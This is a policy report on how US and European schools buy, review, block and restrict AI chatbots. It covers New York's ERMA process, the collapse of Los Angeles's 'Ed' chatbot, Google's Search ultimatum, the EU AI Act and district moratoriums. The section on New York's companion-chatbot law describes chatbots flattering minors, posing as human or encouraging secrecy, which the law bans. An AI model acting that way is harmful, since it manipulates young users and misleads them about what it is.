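Passing ERMA doesn't mean the city will buy the product. ExpandED Schools' *MTAC Vendor ID ERMA PETS Information Sheet* (2023), a guide to working with the city's schools, lists the steps for one type of contract. The vendor submits a proposal, and the city reviews the contract and the teaching on offer, then analyses the price. The proposal next goes to the Panel for Educational Policy, the city's school board. After that, the vendor signs a legal agreement and the city's Comptroller registers the contract. A school can't avoid these steps by accepting a paid product as a gift, because the city bans free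 software from vendors if they would normally charge for it.

ERMA covers only privacy and security, not algorithmic bias, effects on equity or whether a tool helps anyone learn, though the school system has promised to build the capacity to evaluate these. A chatbot could therefore pass even if it marked second-language writers too harshly or gave students every answer. The same guide notes that a vendor's employees need fingerprinting and security clearance if they have contact with students, even online. ERMA has no equivalent test of how a chatbot talks to students.

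USC Rossier (2026), the University of Southern California's education school, argues that districts should treat buying AI as a civil-rights process and consider equity from the start. That seems right for tools that affect grades or support for disabled pupils. Requiring proof of effectiveness before purchase is harder, because a new product has no track record and the vendor may change the underlying model within months. A small trial with a planned evaluation would be more realistic.

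### Data agreements elsewhere

Charlotte-Mecklenburg Schools in North Carolina requires vendors to show that they can protect staff and student data before it buys a digital platform, according to its *Technology Vendor Approval Process*. Under the district's *Vendor Overview*, the vendor fills in a worksheet on the data it will share, signs a confidentiality and security agreement, and completes a self-assessment. A company with several products needs a worksheet for each.

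Charlotte-Mecklenburg doesn't let vendors change any of the wording in its agreement. This saves the district from negotiating with every small vendor and gives pupils the same protection whichever product they use. It works less well with vendors the district can't easily replace, since they can insist on their own terms.

Smaller districts can share the work of negotiating privacy agreements with vendors. *Data Privacy Agreements (DPAs)*, a guide for schools in New York State, describes a registry of agreements that vendors have already signed. A district can "piggyback" on one of these or ask for someone to negotiate a new one for it. The agreements follow a national template with New York's requirements added.

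Adopting existing agreements could save a district a lot of time. Suppose a district uses 300 digital products and spends five hours on the agreement for each one. That is 1,500 hours, or most of a year's work for one employee, not counting time spent evaluating the products. If the district can adopt existing agreements for 250 of them in half an hour each, the total falls to 375 hours.

Even with a shared agreement, someone still has to judge whether a tool suits a particular school. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Rigorous Evaluation of AI Tools* advises districts to check who owns the data, whether the vendor shares it, and who is liable for misuse, errors or a breach. It also recommends that vendors collect only the data they need. This advice is sensible but takes expertise to follow. The Federation of American Scientists' *Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing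 AI Procurement Guardrails* warns that many districts can't properly evaluate vendors' claims or negotiate contracts that protect them against bias, privacy breaches and dependence on one supplier. The memo proposes statewide rules for buying AI, which would reduce the need for each district to have that expertise.

Slow reviews also carry risks. While a teacher waits for approval, pupils can open a consumer chatbot on their phones, with no agreement between the school and the provider. A district that takes six months to approve a safer product may leave pupils using a riskier one until then. This is a reason to make reviews faster, though not to skip them, and to start with the tools that people already use.

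### A licence for everyone, a short list or nothing

In February 2025, California State University (CSU) announced that it would offer ChatGPT Edu to everyone at its 23 campuses, more than 460,000 students and 63,000 staff. The first contract cost about $17 million for 18 months, to mid-2026.

That comes to about $32 for each eligible person, or less than $2 a month, when a personal ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month. But if only a quarter of those eligible used it, the university would pay about $130 per user over the same period.

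The strongest argument for a licence like CSU's is fairness. Without one, students who can afford a subscription get a better chatbot than their classmates, and everyone else relies on free consumer accounts with weaker privacy terms. A licence also lets the university teach students to use a single tool. Critics at CSU objected to spending the money while campuses were cutting courses and jobs. A universal licence can also confuse students, who may receive a ChatGPT account from the university and then find that most of their instructors forbid them to use it.

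For 2026–27, New York City has approved pilots of five products for its high schools: Playlab, Quill, Brisk Teaching, Edia and Intel AI-Ready Schools. High schools can ask to join any of the pilots, and the city decides case by case. Each student may take part in only one. All five products had to pass ERMA, and the city also looked for products that help with writing or maths while leaving the thinking to the student, let teachers build their own tools, or support project work.

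The city expects students to use these tools sparingly. Its examples range from one 10-to-15-minute Quill activity a week to one class period a week for Intel's course. Edia is for practice in class, never for homework. These limits make it easier for teachers to see what students are doing and for the city to notice if a tool isn't working.

New York City has approved a short list of tools for its pilots before deciding exactly how to judge them. It is still developing what it calls a limited evaluation plan. The privacy advocate Leonie Haimson has already objected to some of the approved tools in *Problematic ed tech products now approved for use for NYC schools* (Haimson, 2026). Unless the city compares participating students with similar students who did not take part, it won't learn much about whether the tools helped.

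The Massachusetts Teachers Association, which represents 117,000 educators, wants the state to keep AI out of public education until people fully understand the risks (*Artificial Intelligence (AI) and EdTech*, 2026). Providing no chatbots is also the cheapest option, at least for the technology budget. The union's campaign kit gives members sample requests for information, contract language and school committee resolutions, including one for a policy on approving AI. Teachers could use these to gain a say in purchases that districts often leave to administrators.

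A school that provides no chatbot avoids the risk of choosing a bad vendor, but it has no approved tool to offer students who want to use AI anyway. That seems acceptable for young children, who have little need for a chatbot at school. It is harder to justify at a university, where many courses permit AI and students without a licence have to use their own accounts.

### How Los Angeles's chatbot failed

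In March 2024 the Los Angeles school district launched Ed, a chatbot that appeared as a smiling animated sun. Ed was meant to become a personal assistant for every pupil, telling families about grades, attendance and buses and directing pupils to suitable learning materials. The district had agreed to pay up to $6 million to the start-up AllHere Education, whose earlier business was sending families automated text messages about attendance.

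Three months after the launch, AllHere furloughed most of its staff because it was running out of money. The district had already paid about $3 million when it switched the chatbot off. Other parts of the Ed website did not depend on the chatbot and stayed online.

Chris Whiteley, a former senior engineer at AllHere, then told The 74, an education news site, that the chatbot had mishandled pupils' data. According to Whiteley, it included personal details in prompts even when they weren't needed, shared them with outside companies and sent many requests to servers overseas. Whiteley said this broke the district's privacy rules.

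In November 2024 federal prosecutors charged AllHere's founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with defrauding investors. They alleged that Smith-Griffin told investors the company had made $3.7 million in 2020, when it had made about $11,000, and falsely named New York City's school system as a customer. The allegations don't establish what Smith-Griffin told Los Angeles. But a district can call a vendor's claimed customers as easily as an investor can, and a call to New York could have exposed the second claim.

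A review like ERMA might not have prevented the failure. AllHere could have signed every privacy agreement and still run out of money, and a form would not have revealed where its servers were sending prompts. To find that out, the district would have needed someone to inspect the data leaving the chatbot before and after launch. It also needed to examine the company's accounts and plan for the data if the company closed.

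The Los Angeles school district could have limited the damage by starting with one modest task, such as answering questions about bus times, in a few schools. Instead it promised an assistant that would draw on many kinds of pupil record, and chose a company with little experience of building one. The district was unlucky in its vendor, but it could have found most of the warning signs.

### Blocking a chatbot

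A district can switch off its own chatbot by ending the service. Stopping pupils from using somebody else's is harder. American schools already filter the web, partly because the Children's Internet Protection Act requires them to protect pupils from harmful content, and they can use the same equipment against chatbots. They have four main ways to do it:

| Control | What it can stop | What gets past it |
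|---|---|---|
| Filter on the school network | Chatbot websites on the school's wifi | Phones on mobile data, and AI inside permitted websites |
| Settings on school-issued devices | Chosen websites and apps, even when the device is at home | Pupils' own phones and computers |
| Settings on school accounts | Services for anyone signed in with that account | Personal accounts, and features that have no off switch |
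| Browser software that changes web pages | A particular box or button on a page | Other browsers and devices, and pages that the vendor redesigns |

A network filter works well against a chatbot with its own web address, but badly when a company puts AI inside a product that the school needs. The filter can usually identify the site a pupil is visiting, but encryption hides what is on the page. If a school blocks Google's address to remove an AI summary, it also blocks the search results.

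Some schools install software that decrypts and inspects pupils' web traffic or reads the page in the browser. This gives them finer control, but it also lets the school or another vendor see far more of what pupils read and write. A district that restricts chatbots to protect privacy should carefully consider this loss of privacy before using such software to enforce the restriction.

When AI is one feature of a larger product, the simplest solution is for the vendor to turn off the AI and leave the rest running. New York City has to deal with such products on a large scale because it bars software with student-facing generative AI through eighth grade and limits it in high school. Days before classes began, it was still unclear which tools the policy affected, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026).

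By late October, city officials had a list of 38 products that they said violated the policy. Chalkbeat's *NYC barred 38 AI tools in schools* (2026) reports that the list included a chatbot the Education Department had developed itself. Some companies argued that their products did not belong on the list.

Disputes over what counts as "student-facing" are hard to avoid. A reading program might use generative AI to write practice questions, which a teacher approves before pupils see them. This is student-facing if the term includes pupils reading the AI's output, and not only pupils typing to it. A district needs to settle this in its definition, tell vendors which feature is the problem, and then check a pupil's account to confirm that the feature is gone. The check is worth repeating after each major update, since vendors can add AI to a product long after it has passed review.

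None of this affects pupils' own phones. Blocking can keep chatbots out of lessons and off school laptops, which may be all a district wants. But pupils can still use AI for homework, so a teacher who needs to know what they can do alone still has to watch them do it.

### Google's ultimatum on search

Google's products made all these problems worse. The company dominates American classroom technology with its cheap Chromebook laptops, Google Docs, and Google Classroom, which teachers use to assign and collect work. In August 2026 Google said it had turned on its Gemini chatbot for many school pupils who use Classroom. Weeks later, New York and Los Angeles announced one-year moratoriums on student use of generative AI. New York's covered pupils up to eighth grade.

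On 3 November Google changed course, promising new controls for schools and a feature called Guided Learning in *Designing responsible AI for learning* (Phillips, 2026). Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools* that Gemini, Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Classroom and Google Search would be off for school pupils' accounts until administrators turned them on. The changes would take effect early in 2027, starting in January according to LA School Report's *New AI ‘Ultimatum’ Sparks Concern Over Google’s Power in California Schools* (2026).

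Turning chatbots off by default was roughly what critics had wanted since August. But Search now includes two AI features, and Google would not offer schools a version without them. AI Overview puts a generated summary above many search results, and AI Mode lets the user converse with a chatbot. Administrators could either accept Search with these features or block it. If they blocked it, pupils would see a message from their school that Search was unavailable, according to *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI* (McNeal, 2026).

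The choice is especially awkward for New York City, which does not permit software with student-facing generative AI in a 12-year-old's grade. Read literally, the policy would rule out Google Search, because a pupil who looks up "mitochondria" may get an AI summary before any links.

#### Google's reasons

Google presented the change as giving schools "more choice, not less", Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access*. Schools do have more choice over Gemini, which now stays off unless they turn it on, but they have less over Search, because they can no longer choose to have only the links.

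The company's other reason was technical. Chris Phillips, its vice president for education, told The New York Times that "Search and AI are deeply integrated." In a broad sense this must be right, because search engines have long used machine learning to interpret queries and rank pages. But New York's restriction applies only to generative AI, and parents are objecting to the generated answer at the top of the page, while few object to how Google ranks links.

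It seems possible to separate that answer from search, at least from the pupil's point of view. Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey (2026) report in *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* that Los Angeles had already disabled AI Mode on pupils' school devices at the start of the school year, while staff kept it. A school board committee discussed Google's announcement on Friday 13 November, and by the following Monday AI Overview had disappeared too. The district didn't announce the change, but parents confirmed it by filming laptop screens. Fairfax County in Virginia has developed browser plug-ins that remove the summaries.

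*How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?* (Merod, 2026) reports that Los Angeles has used another company's app to remove AI summaries from Google search pages. This shows that pupils can have a usable search page without a summary. It doesn't prove that Google could easily stop generating summaries, because the software may only hide those already generated. Hundreds of Google employees signed a petition asking the company to let schools turn off AI features without losing Search.

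Google may also have commercial reasons. José Antonio Bowen, a consultant on classroom technology, told Rogelberg that integrating AI into everything surely cuts the company's costs, since it can maintain one product instead of two. Rogelberg also cites a 2020 internal Google presentation on the value of winning over children early, which described their loyalty as lasting "potentially for life". Google said at the time that the documents misrepresented its work. Neither point proves why Google made this decision, but both are more convincing explanations than that a company of its size is unable to leave out a summary.

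#### The objections

Merod reports that Kelly Gonez, a member of the Los Angeles school board, called the announcement a "very cynical effort to really hold school districts hostage". Gonez noted that it came soon after the two largest districts had restricted AI. New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, accused Google of trying to "use its monopoly power to force AI into our public schools". A photograph in the Associated Press' *Google Faces Lawsuit From Parents Over AI in Schools* (2026) shows students, teachers and parents protesting opposite Google's office in Chicago on 11 November.

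Parents from eight states sued Google on 1 December in a federal court in Texas. ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026) reports that they want no money, only an order that Google "eliminate" Gemini from its education products. This goes much further than the districts' demand for an off switch, because if the parents won, even schools that wanted Gemini could not have it.

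Three Democratic members of Congress, Greg Casar, Becca Balint and Pramila Jayapal, were among lawmakers who asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. Their letter accuses Google of using its dominance in search to get Guided Learning into classrooms ahead of rival tutoring products. That argument will depend partly on whether a school can turn on Search without also giving pupils Guided Learning.

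Guided Learning, Google's response to the complaint that AI does pupils' thinking for them, is supposed to take pupils through a problem step by step instead of giving a quick answer. This could be an improvement on AI Overview, but in late November it was still a pilot and not yet available. It also doesn't address part of the objection, because some parents and teachers want pupils to read several sources and decide for themselves which to believe, rather than use a better AI tutor in the search box.

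#### Where the dispute stood in December

By early December, Google had not agreed to offer schools Search without AI. The company said it would review the parents' claims and that schools had control over the technology in their classrooms. Los Angeles was still blocking the AI summaries, and Chicago was resisting too, according to *A big fight over a little box of text* (Altavena, 2026). Software companies were competing to sell districts a workaround.

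With this workaround, a district would turn on Search with AI in Google's settings and then pay another company to remove the AI. The blocker could stop working if Google redesigned the page, and the second company would need its own privacy review. Still, it may be the best choice available in January for a district that wants to keep Google's links.

Districts with no objection to AI also need to act, because Search will be off by default. If a school's administrator misses the announcement, its pupils could be unable to search Google at all.

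### How far suppliers limit a school's policy

A supplier's power over a school depends mainly on how hard it is for the school to stop using its product. A search engine is fairly easy to replace. Jack Kelanic, the Los Angeles district's chief information officer, told a board committee, "We can change the default search engine literally overnight." Pupils might get worse results, and the district would have to check that the new search engine had no AI summaries, but nobody would lose any schoolwork.

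Leaving Google entirely would be much harder. Chromebooks are in about 80% of American classrooms, according to the parents' lawsuit. A district that gave them up would have to buy new laptops, move years of documents, and retrain its teachers. Google can therefore make unpopular changes to one product with little risk that a district will abandon the rest. If it had tied AI to Google Docs instead of Search, Los Angeles could hardly have promised to switch overnight.

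Still, Google reversed its August decision on Gemini within three months, after the two largest districts restricted AI and parents complained. Schools are valuable customers, partly because pupils later choose their own software. A single small district has little influence, but several large ones that demanded the same off switch might well get it. They could also write the switch into their contracts and require vendors to give notice before adding AI and to keep new AI features off until the district has reviewed them.

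A university with a ChatGPT Edu licence can decline to renew it, but by then staff may have built courses around the tool, and the vendor can ask for a higher price. Assignments that work with any chatbot and a shorter contract would make it easier to leave.

Suppliers have much less influence over the rest of a chatbot policy. Google can decide whether a school's search page includes an AI summary, but it can't decide whether a pupil may quote the summary in an essay, must disclose it or will take the exam without it. A teacher who wants pupils to compare sources can still set and mark that task, whatever the search page shows.

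## What the ethics clauses require

Ethics clauses are meant for cases where a school uses a chatbot unethically even though it follows privacy law and its students do all their own work. Suppose a teacher has an approved chatbot mark 30 essays and hands back the grades without reading the essays. The contract protects the data and nobody has cheated, but the students could fairly object that no person judged their work.

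Some policies treat academic integrity as part of ethics. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the ethical use of artificial intelligence and data* (2026), which advise teachers and school leaders, list five ethical considerations: human dignity, fairness, trust, academic integrity and "justified choice" (roughly, making decisions together and giving reasons for them). This grouping is defensible, since cheating is a moral matter too, but schools already have a procedure for cheating and may have none for a pupil who thinks a chatbot treated them unfairly.

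The guidelines are not binding. They present their principles as questions for schools to ask about a tool, and a "no" doesn't necessarily rule the tool out.

A clause is checkable if someone could tell from a school's actions whether the school had broken it. Many ethics clauses are not checkable. They can still help a committee think about a product that no rule covers, but a parent would struggle to use one in a complaint.

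### Human responsibility for decisions

New York City Public Schools lets staff use AI to plan lessons and handle operational work. It forbids them to use AI for grading, monitoring behaviour, or making decisions about students, such as placement, promotion and graduation. Only qualified staff may provide counselling, crisis intervention and therapeutic support. A parent whose child is placed in the lower maths group can ask for a yes-or-no answer on whether software had any part in the decision.

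The same policy also states that AI "does not replace professional judgment". Nobody could check whether teachers comply, because a teacher who accepts every chatbot suggestion can claim to have judged each one and found it good.

The city's rule that qualified professionals must develop special education documents falls between the two, because it is unclear whether a psychologist may have a chatbot draft one paragraph of a plan and then correct it. GovTech's *NYC Schools Prohibit AI for Grading, Discipline, IEPs* reports that the city's earlier traffic-light draft was stricter, because it barred schools from using AI to develop the plans at all.

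A ban is easier to enforce than a rule requiring human review of the output, since a busy reviewer may approve whatever appears on the screen. But a ban also excludes some uses that could make decisions fairer. For example, New York's wording seems to forbid using software to compare a teacher's grades across a year and flag similar essays that got very different marks, even if the teacher decides what to do about them.

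### Education under the EU AI Act

The European Union has made parts of this principle law. Its 2024 AI Act bans some uses of AI and puts heavy duties on others it classes as high-risk.

One ban applies directly to schools and universities. Since February 2025 they have not been allowed to use AI to recognise emotions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview of the law. There are exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines for educators give examples of where the limit lies:

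- Exam software may track a student's eyes to catch them looking at hidden notes, but may not also infer that the student is anxious.
- A learner may choose a language app that reads emotions, but a school may not require students to use it.
- Student actors may practise with emotion recognition in a role-play, provided the results can't affect their evaluation.

Limante (2026) explains in *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act and Its Implications for AI in Education* that the ban applies only to inferences drawn from biometric data, meaning data about the body or physical behaviour. A chatbot that guesses from a pupil's typed words that the pupil is upset therefore seems to fall outside the ban, while one that guesses this from the pupil's voice probably falls within it.

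The high-risk rules cover four uses in education. The examples below come from the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026).

| Use | High-risk | Not high-risk under this heading |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting or assigning students | Software that evaluates applications | A university chatbot that answers questions about how to apply |
| Evaluating what students have learned | A system that proposes grades for work that counts | A pronunciation tool that students use only for practice |
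| Deciding a student's level of education | A tool that places new students in beginner or advanced classes | Course suggestions for a student's own use |
| Monitoring students during tests | Software that watches for cheating in an exam | A plagiarism check on homework |

Companies that sell high-risk systems will have to manage the systems' risks, use good-quality data and show that the systems meet the Act's requirements. Schools that use them will have to provide human oversight, train staff and keep logs. Limante adds that public institutions must register their use in an EU database, and that some users must first assess the effect on people's fundamental rights.

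None of these duties applies yet. An amendment in summer 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives missing technical standards as one reason. The bodies writing the standards had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Until December 2027, a European school that grades with AI must follow privacy law but not the high-risk rules.

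#### Why most study chatbots fall outside

An ordinary study chatbot usually falls outside the high-risk rules because it doesn't decide anything about the student. The European Commission's draft classes summative evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification, as high-risk, but not formative evaluation, which helps a student improve. A chatbot that explains photosynthesis or criticises a practice essay is therefore not high-risk. Neither is one that students choose for themselves, unless it leads to a recognised credential. The provider must still tell users that they are dealing with AI where this isn't obvious.

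How the school uses the output can matter more than the software. The draft gives the example of a learning assistant that reports on each pupil at the end of a unit. If the teacher uses those reports to decide grades, the system is high-risk, even though it also gives ordinary feedback. A school that buys a tutoring chatbot only for practice could therefore fall under the high-risk rules if a teacher later uses its scores for end-of-year reports.

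The Act exempts some narrow tasks, such as averaging marks that a teacher has already given. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles students, that is, uses their personal data to assess or predict something about them.

The boundaries of high-risk use are not settled. The European Commission's guidelines for educators list progress tracking as high-risk, but its later draft generally excludes platforms that track progress to inform teachers. The draft is more detailed and probably the better guide, but it may change. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI general principles* (2026) state that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

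It seems odd that the draft treats software that watches students in an exam as high-risk, but not software that checks their homework for plagiarism. The reason is that the checking happens after the work is finished. By the same reasoning, an AI detector that a university runs on take-home essays would also fall outside the monitoring category, though a wrong flag can harm a student as much as a mistake by exam software.

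### Fairness

Fairness clauses are often the broadest in a policy. The Stony Brook University Senate's *Statement of Principles Guiding Informed and Responsible Adoption and Use* includes a commitment that AI adoption "must account for potential harms" to, among other things, "epistemic diversity", or the variety of ways people know and reason. This commitment is so broad that it would be hard to name a purchase that clearly violated it.

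Another clause in the statement recommends that the New York university assess the risks of an AI system before deploying it, covering bias, accessibility, privacy, security, intellectual property and dependence on the vendor. This clause is much more useful because an auditor could ask to see the assessment and, if there isn't one, conclude that the university hasn't followed the recommendation. A committee approved the statement in November 2025 and revised it in April 2026, but the line for the full Senate's adoption is blank, so it is best read as the committee's position.

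The University of Hartford's *GenAI Guiding Principles for Faculty and Students* (2025) call on campus leaders to evaluate AI systems regularly for bias, but set no interval, method or standard for passing. A university could make the clause more definite without inspecting the model. It could give a chatbot the same 200 essays twice, changing only the students' names or a few features of dialect, and compare the feedback. If the comments on one version were consistently harsher, the university would have a specific finding to take to the vendor.

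### Transparency by staff

Disclosure rules are stricter for students than for staff. Students at Robert Morris University, for example, must supply their prompts. Under the Stony Brook University Senate's statement, faculty, staff and academic leaders are to disclose their AI use "when feasible", which leaves each person to decide when that is. University of Hartford faculty "should be transparent" about using AI in course design, content and research, but the principles don't specify whom they should tell or how.

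New York City requires schools to notify families when students take part in the approved AI pilots and career courses. This transparency rule is easier to check, because a family either received a notice or did not, though it concerns programs rather than individual teachers.

Universities could write an equally definite rule for lecturers, asking them to disclose AI use whenever the resulting text reaches students or affects a mark. They could do this with a line such as "I drafted these quiz questions with ChatGPT and checked the answers." This would take a few seconds and give students an example of the disclosure the university wants from them. It would be unreasonable to make lecturers report every email that a chatbot tidied up.

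### Equal access

Many policies promise that everyone will benefit from AI, but no one can test this promise until a school specifies who should receive which benefits.

New York City's rules on student AI use exempt assistive technology in a disabled student's education plan. A team that knows the student decides what technology the student needs. If a teacher takes the tool away, the parents can cite the plan, and the law requires the school to provide the tool whatever the AI policy says. Students learning English will also keep "other necessary tools", but the policy doesn't specify who decides which tools are necessary. A teacher who thinks a student relies too much on a translation chatbot and a parent who thinks it is essential could both cite that phrase.

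The city's earlier draft was firmer on translation. GovTech reports that it required qualified staff to review AI translations and disability accommodations. Schools can check whether this is done, and the rule is sensible because a mistake in a letter about a child's medication could be dangerous. But review could be slow in a school where families speak 20 languages and the staff can't read most of them.

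A universal licence like California State University's narrows the gap between students who pay for a chatbot and those who can't, though some can still buy a better one. A fairer rule for graded work would let students use only a tool that the institution provides to all of them. Instructors could at least check that their own assignment briefs follow this rule, even if they can't see what students do at home.

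Some students also lack a reliable connection or a suitable device. The European Commission's guidelines suggest offering them an offline or alternative way to complete the work. A head teacher can check this by asking to see the alternative. The guidelines also include the question of whether a tool treats learners "respectfully", which is much harder to answer.

### Protection of the young

Age limits are the easiest protection to state. UNESCO's 2023 guidance proposed 13 as the minimum age for independent conversations with generative AI. OpenAI's consumer terms in 2025 also set a minimum of 13 and required users under 18 to have a parent's permission.

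These limits are easier to enforce against schools than against children. A ten-year-old can type in a false date of birth. But a teacher who tells a class of ten-year-olds to use their own ChatGPT accounts for homework has plainly ignored the limit. An age limit also does little for a 14-year-old who is allowed to use the chatbot but may still be too young to recognise bad advice.

The European Commission's guidelines include a question for teachers about whether they have noticed AI affecting students' motivation or mood. The question is good for staff discussion, but an inspector could not use it to decide whether a school had protected its students.

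#### Companion chatbots

Lawmakers have gone further with companion chatbots, which act as a friend or romantic partner. In October 2026, New York State passed a law that, from 1 January 2027, bans a dozen "unsafe" features when these chatbots interact with minors. According to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), the chatbots may not suggest that they are real people with emotions, produce sexually explicit material, encourage secrecy or use flattery.

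The companies must also check users' ages. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that they must offer more than one method, including one that doesn't require government ID, and delete the age data afterwards. Penalties can reach $25,000 per violation.

Some of these bans are easy to test. An investigator could open an account as a 15-year-old and ask the chatbot whether it is human. A ban on flattery is harder to test, because a chatbot that calls a weak paragraph "a brilliant start" may be flattering the pupil or encouraging them as a kind teacher would. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told LaCasse that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

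The law targets developers, not schools, and an ordinary study chatbot is not sold as a companion. But education companies like to give their products names and personalities, as with the smiling sun in Los Angeles. A school choosing a chatbot tutor that remembers pupils and asks about their day should find out whether the vendor thinks the law covers it, and what the chatbot does when a pupil says they are lonely.

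California took a different approach in September 2026. Its laws require chatbot developers to assess the risks to children and undergo independent audits, Levy reports. They also limit chatbot sessions, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. An audit can examine a product more thoroughly than a test account can, but its value depends on what the auditor must check. The same package lets families opt out of school laptops, according to the Associated Press' *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026). A teacher who plans a lesson around a chatbot will therefore need another version for pupils without a laptop.

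### Whether broad principles change practice

None of the findings covered so far directly tests whether broad principles change what people do, and they offer little evidence that they do. Few district policies cite their state's guidance, so a state's principles may never reach teachers. Even a specific requirement to declare AI use had very different results at two universities. Most students at King's Business School did not complete the declaration, while everyone in one course at the University of Cape Town did.

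These cases differ in too many ways to prove much, but they suggest that a specific duty can fail just as a vague one can, especially if nobody seems to act on the result. A university could find out more by asking half its departments to "be transparent" about staff AI use and giving the other half a sentence to complete in each syllabus. A term later, it could count the disclosures and ask students what they knew about their lecturers' use of AI.

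### A teacher has a chatbot draft the feedback

A history teacher forbids students to draft their essays with a chatbot, then uses an approved chatbot to draft comments on those essays.

Students could reasonably call this hypocrisy, because the teacher has told them that writing is worth the effort and then avoided it. If a chatbot's prose is too empty to submit, it's not obvious why it is worth reading as feedback. The students may also have to disclose any AI use, while the teacher keeps quiet about theirs. At a university, they may feel that they are paying for a lecturer's attention and getting something they could have had for free.

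Teachers can consistently use a chatbot to draft comments even if students may not use one to write essays, because the two tasks have different purposes. Students write essays to learn how to build an argument and to show that they can, and the school has no other use for the essays. Teachers write comments to help students improve, and a comment can do that whoever drafted it. Maths teachers similarly use answer books when marking work that students must do without them.

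This reply seems right about drafting, but it doesn't excuse secrecy. It also fails if the teacher hasn't read the essays. Marking helps a teacher find out, for example, that half the class has confused two treaties, and a teacher who skips the reading may not notice until the exam.

Teachers who use a chatbot to write feedback will find the charge of hypocrisy harder to answer if they also forbid students to ask one for feedback, because a student who requested the same comments would be committing misconduct. The main difference is that the teacher checks the comments, so a teacher who passes them on unread has no good defence.

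Institutions differ on whether teachers may use AI to comment on student work without grading it. The University of Hartford's principles rule this out, since AI "should not be used to provide student feedback or grade assignments". New York City bans AI grading but doesn't mention feedback, so comments without a grade may be acceptable there. Under the European Commission's draft, the comments would be high-risk only if they helped to decide a grade. The Commission's guidelines for educators describe English teachers trying out AI comments on essays, and suggest asking whether the teacher can adjust the comments before students use them.

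Where the rules permit it, the teacher could read each essay, note the two or three points that matter most, have the chatbot turn the notes into full comments, and correct the result. The teacher should tell the class in advance. If this cut the time per essay from 12 minutes to eight, a teacher with 100 students would save almost seven hours on each assignment. The teacher should also decide the mark before seeing the chatbot's draft, because a fluent list of faults could make an essay look worse than it is.

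## School moratoriums on student chatbot use

A moratorium is a time-limited ban on student chatbot use while a school system writes a longer-term policy, whereas a permanent ban has no end date. A district can enforce either kind of ban with a network block, or use a block just to keep one website out of lessons. A teacher's ban on chatbots for one essay is only a course rule, and the same pupils may use them for the next assignment.

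A district that declares a moratorium on student chatbot use also has to work out what should replace it, because a pause makes little sense otherwise. News reports tend to call moratoriums and other restrictions alike "bans".

### From the ChatGPT blocks to the 2026 restrictions

The Los Angeles school district blocked ChatGPT in December 2022, within weeks of its release. New York City blocked it on school devices and networks in January 2023. Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland soon did the same (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*).

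By May 2023, New York's schools chancellor, David Banks, was ready to "embrace" ChatGPT's potential, only four months after the block and too soon to have learned much about its effect on pupils' work. In August, the Los Angeles superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, said the district was looking into a more permissive policy. In October, LAUSD's *Responsible Use Policy* (2023) extended the district's technology rules to cover generative AI. Before the latest restrictions, Los Angeles pupils aged 13 or over could use approved tools after completing digital citizenship lessons and reviewing that policy, according to K-12 Dive.

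New York tried again in March 2026 with its traffic-light draft. Almost all student use fell under the yellow light, which left the decision to individual teachers. Parents and teachers objected, and in June the new chancellor, Kamar Samuels, paused the draft and admitted that it had "missed the mark". The city also froze software purchases for nearly two months. On 2 September, Samuels and Mayor Zohran Mamdani announced a much stricter policy.

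Los Angeles revealed its own restrictions the same day, almost by accident. The school board had voted unanimously in June to limit screen time. Blume (2026) reports in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* that senior administrators then blocked generative AI on their own authority, in the spirit of that vote, and that board members found out at a committee meeting. One member, Kelly Gonez, had thought the previous year's policy still applied. Another, Nick Melvoin, didn't oppose the restrictions but was uneasy that they "didn't really come from the board". Parents who had come to demand a moratorium had to revise their speeches as they spoke.

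### New York and Los Angeles compared

| | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils covered | Nearly 600,000, from the program for two-year-olds through eighth grade | About 378,000, in every grade |
| What they may not use | Software with student-facing generative AI | Generative AI on district devices |
| High schools | Limited use, including five pilots | The same block as other grades |
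| Teachers | May use AI for planning | May use AI on district devices |
| Length | One year | The 2026–27 school year |
| Who decided | The mayor and chancellor | Senior administrators |
| Next step | An advisory coalition reports in April 2027 | A committee makes recommendations by the end of the school year |

New York's moratorium covers about two-thirds of the city's pupils, according to the NYC Mayor's Office in *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). The Los Angeles figure comes from Mills Rodrigo. *Three Years to Adopt, One Summer to Undo* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post, explains that some reports give a total closer to 565,000, which includes independent charter schools and adult programs.

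Los Angeles covers more grades than New York but regulates less of what those students do. Blume reports that the district has no policy yet on students' own devices, although it can track what they do there while signed in to a district account. If a teacher asked a sixth-grade class to question a chatbot on their phones, this would plainly violate New York's policy, because the school would be using student-facing AI. The Los Angeles block on district devices would not prevent it.

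New York also exempts assistive technology in a disabled student's education plan, tools for students learning English, required computer-based reading and maths assessments, and career courses. Chalkbeat gives the examples of eye-tracking software for students with cerebral palsy and Hello App, a city program that helps English learners communicate with teachers.

The city's five high school pilots can include at most 50,000 students, about 17% of its high school students. Each school may enter no more than five classes, and a trained educator must supervise all use. Every high school student also takes two 45-minute lessons a year on how AI works and where it goes wrong. Companion chatbots are banned in all grades.

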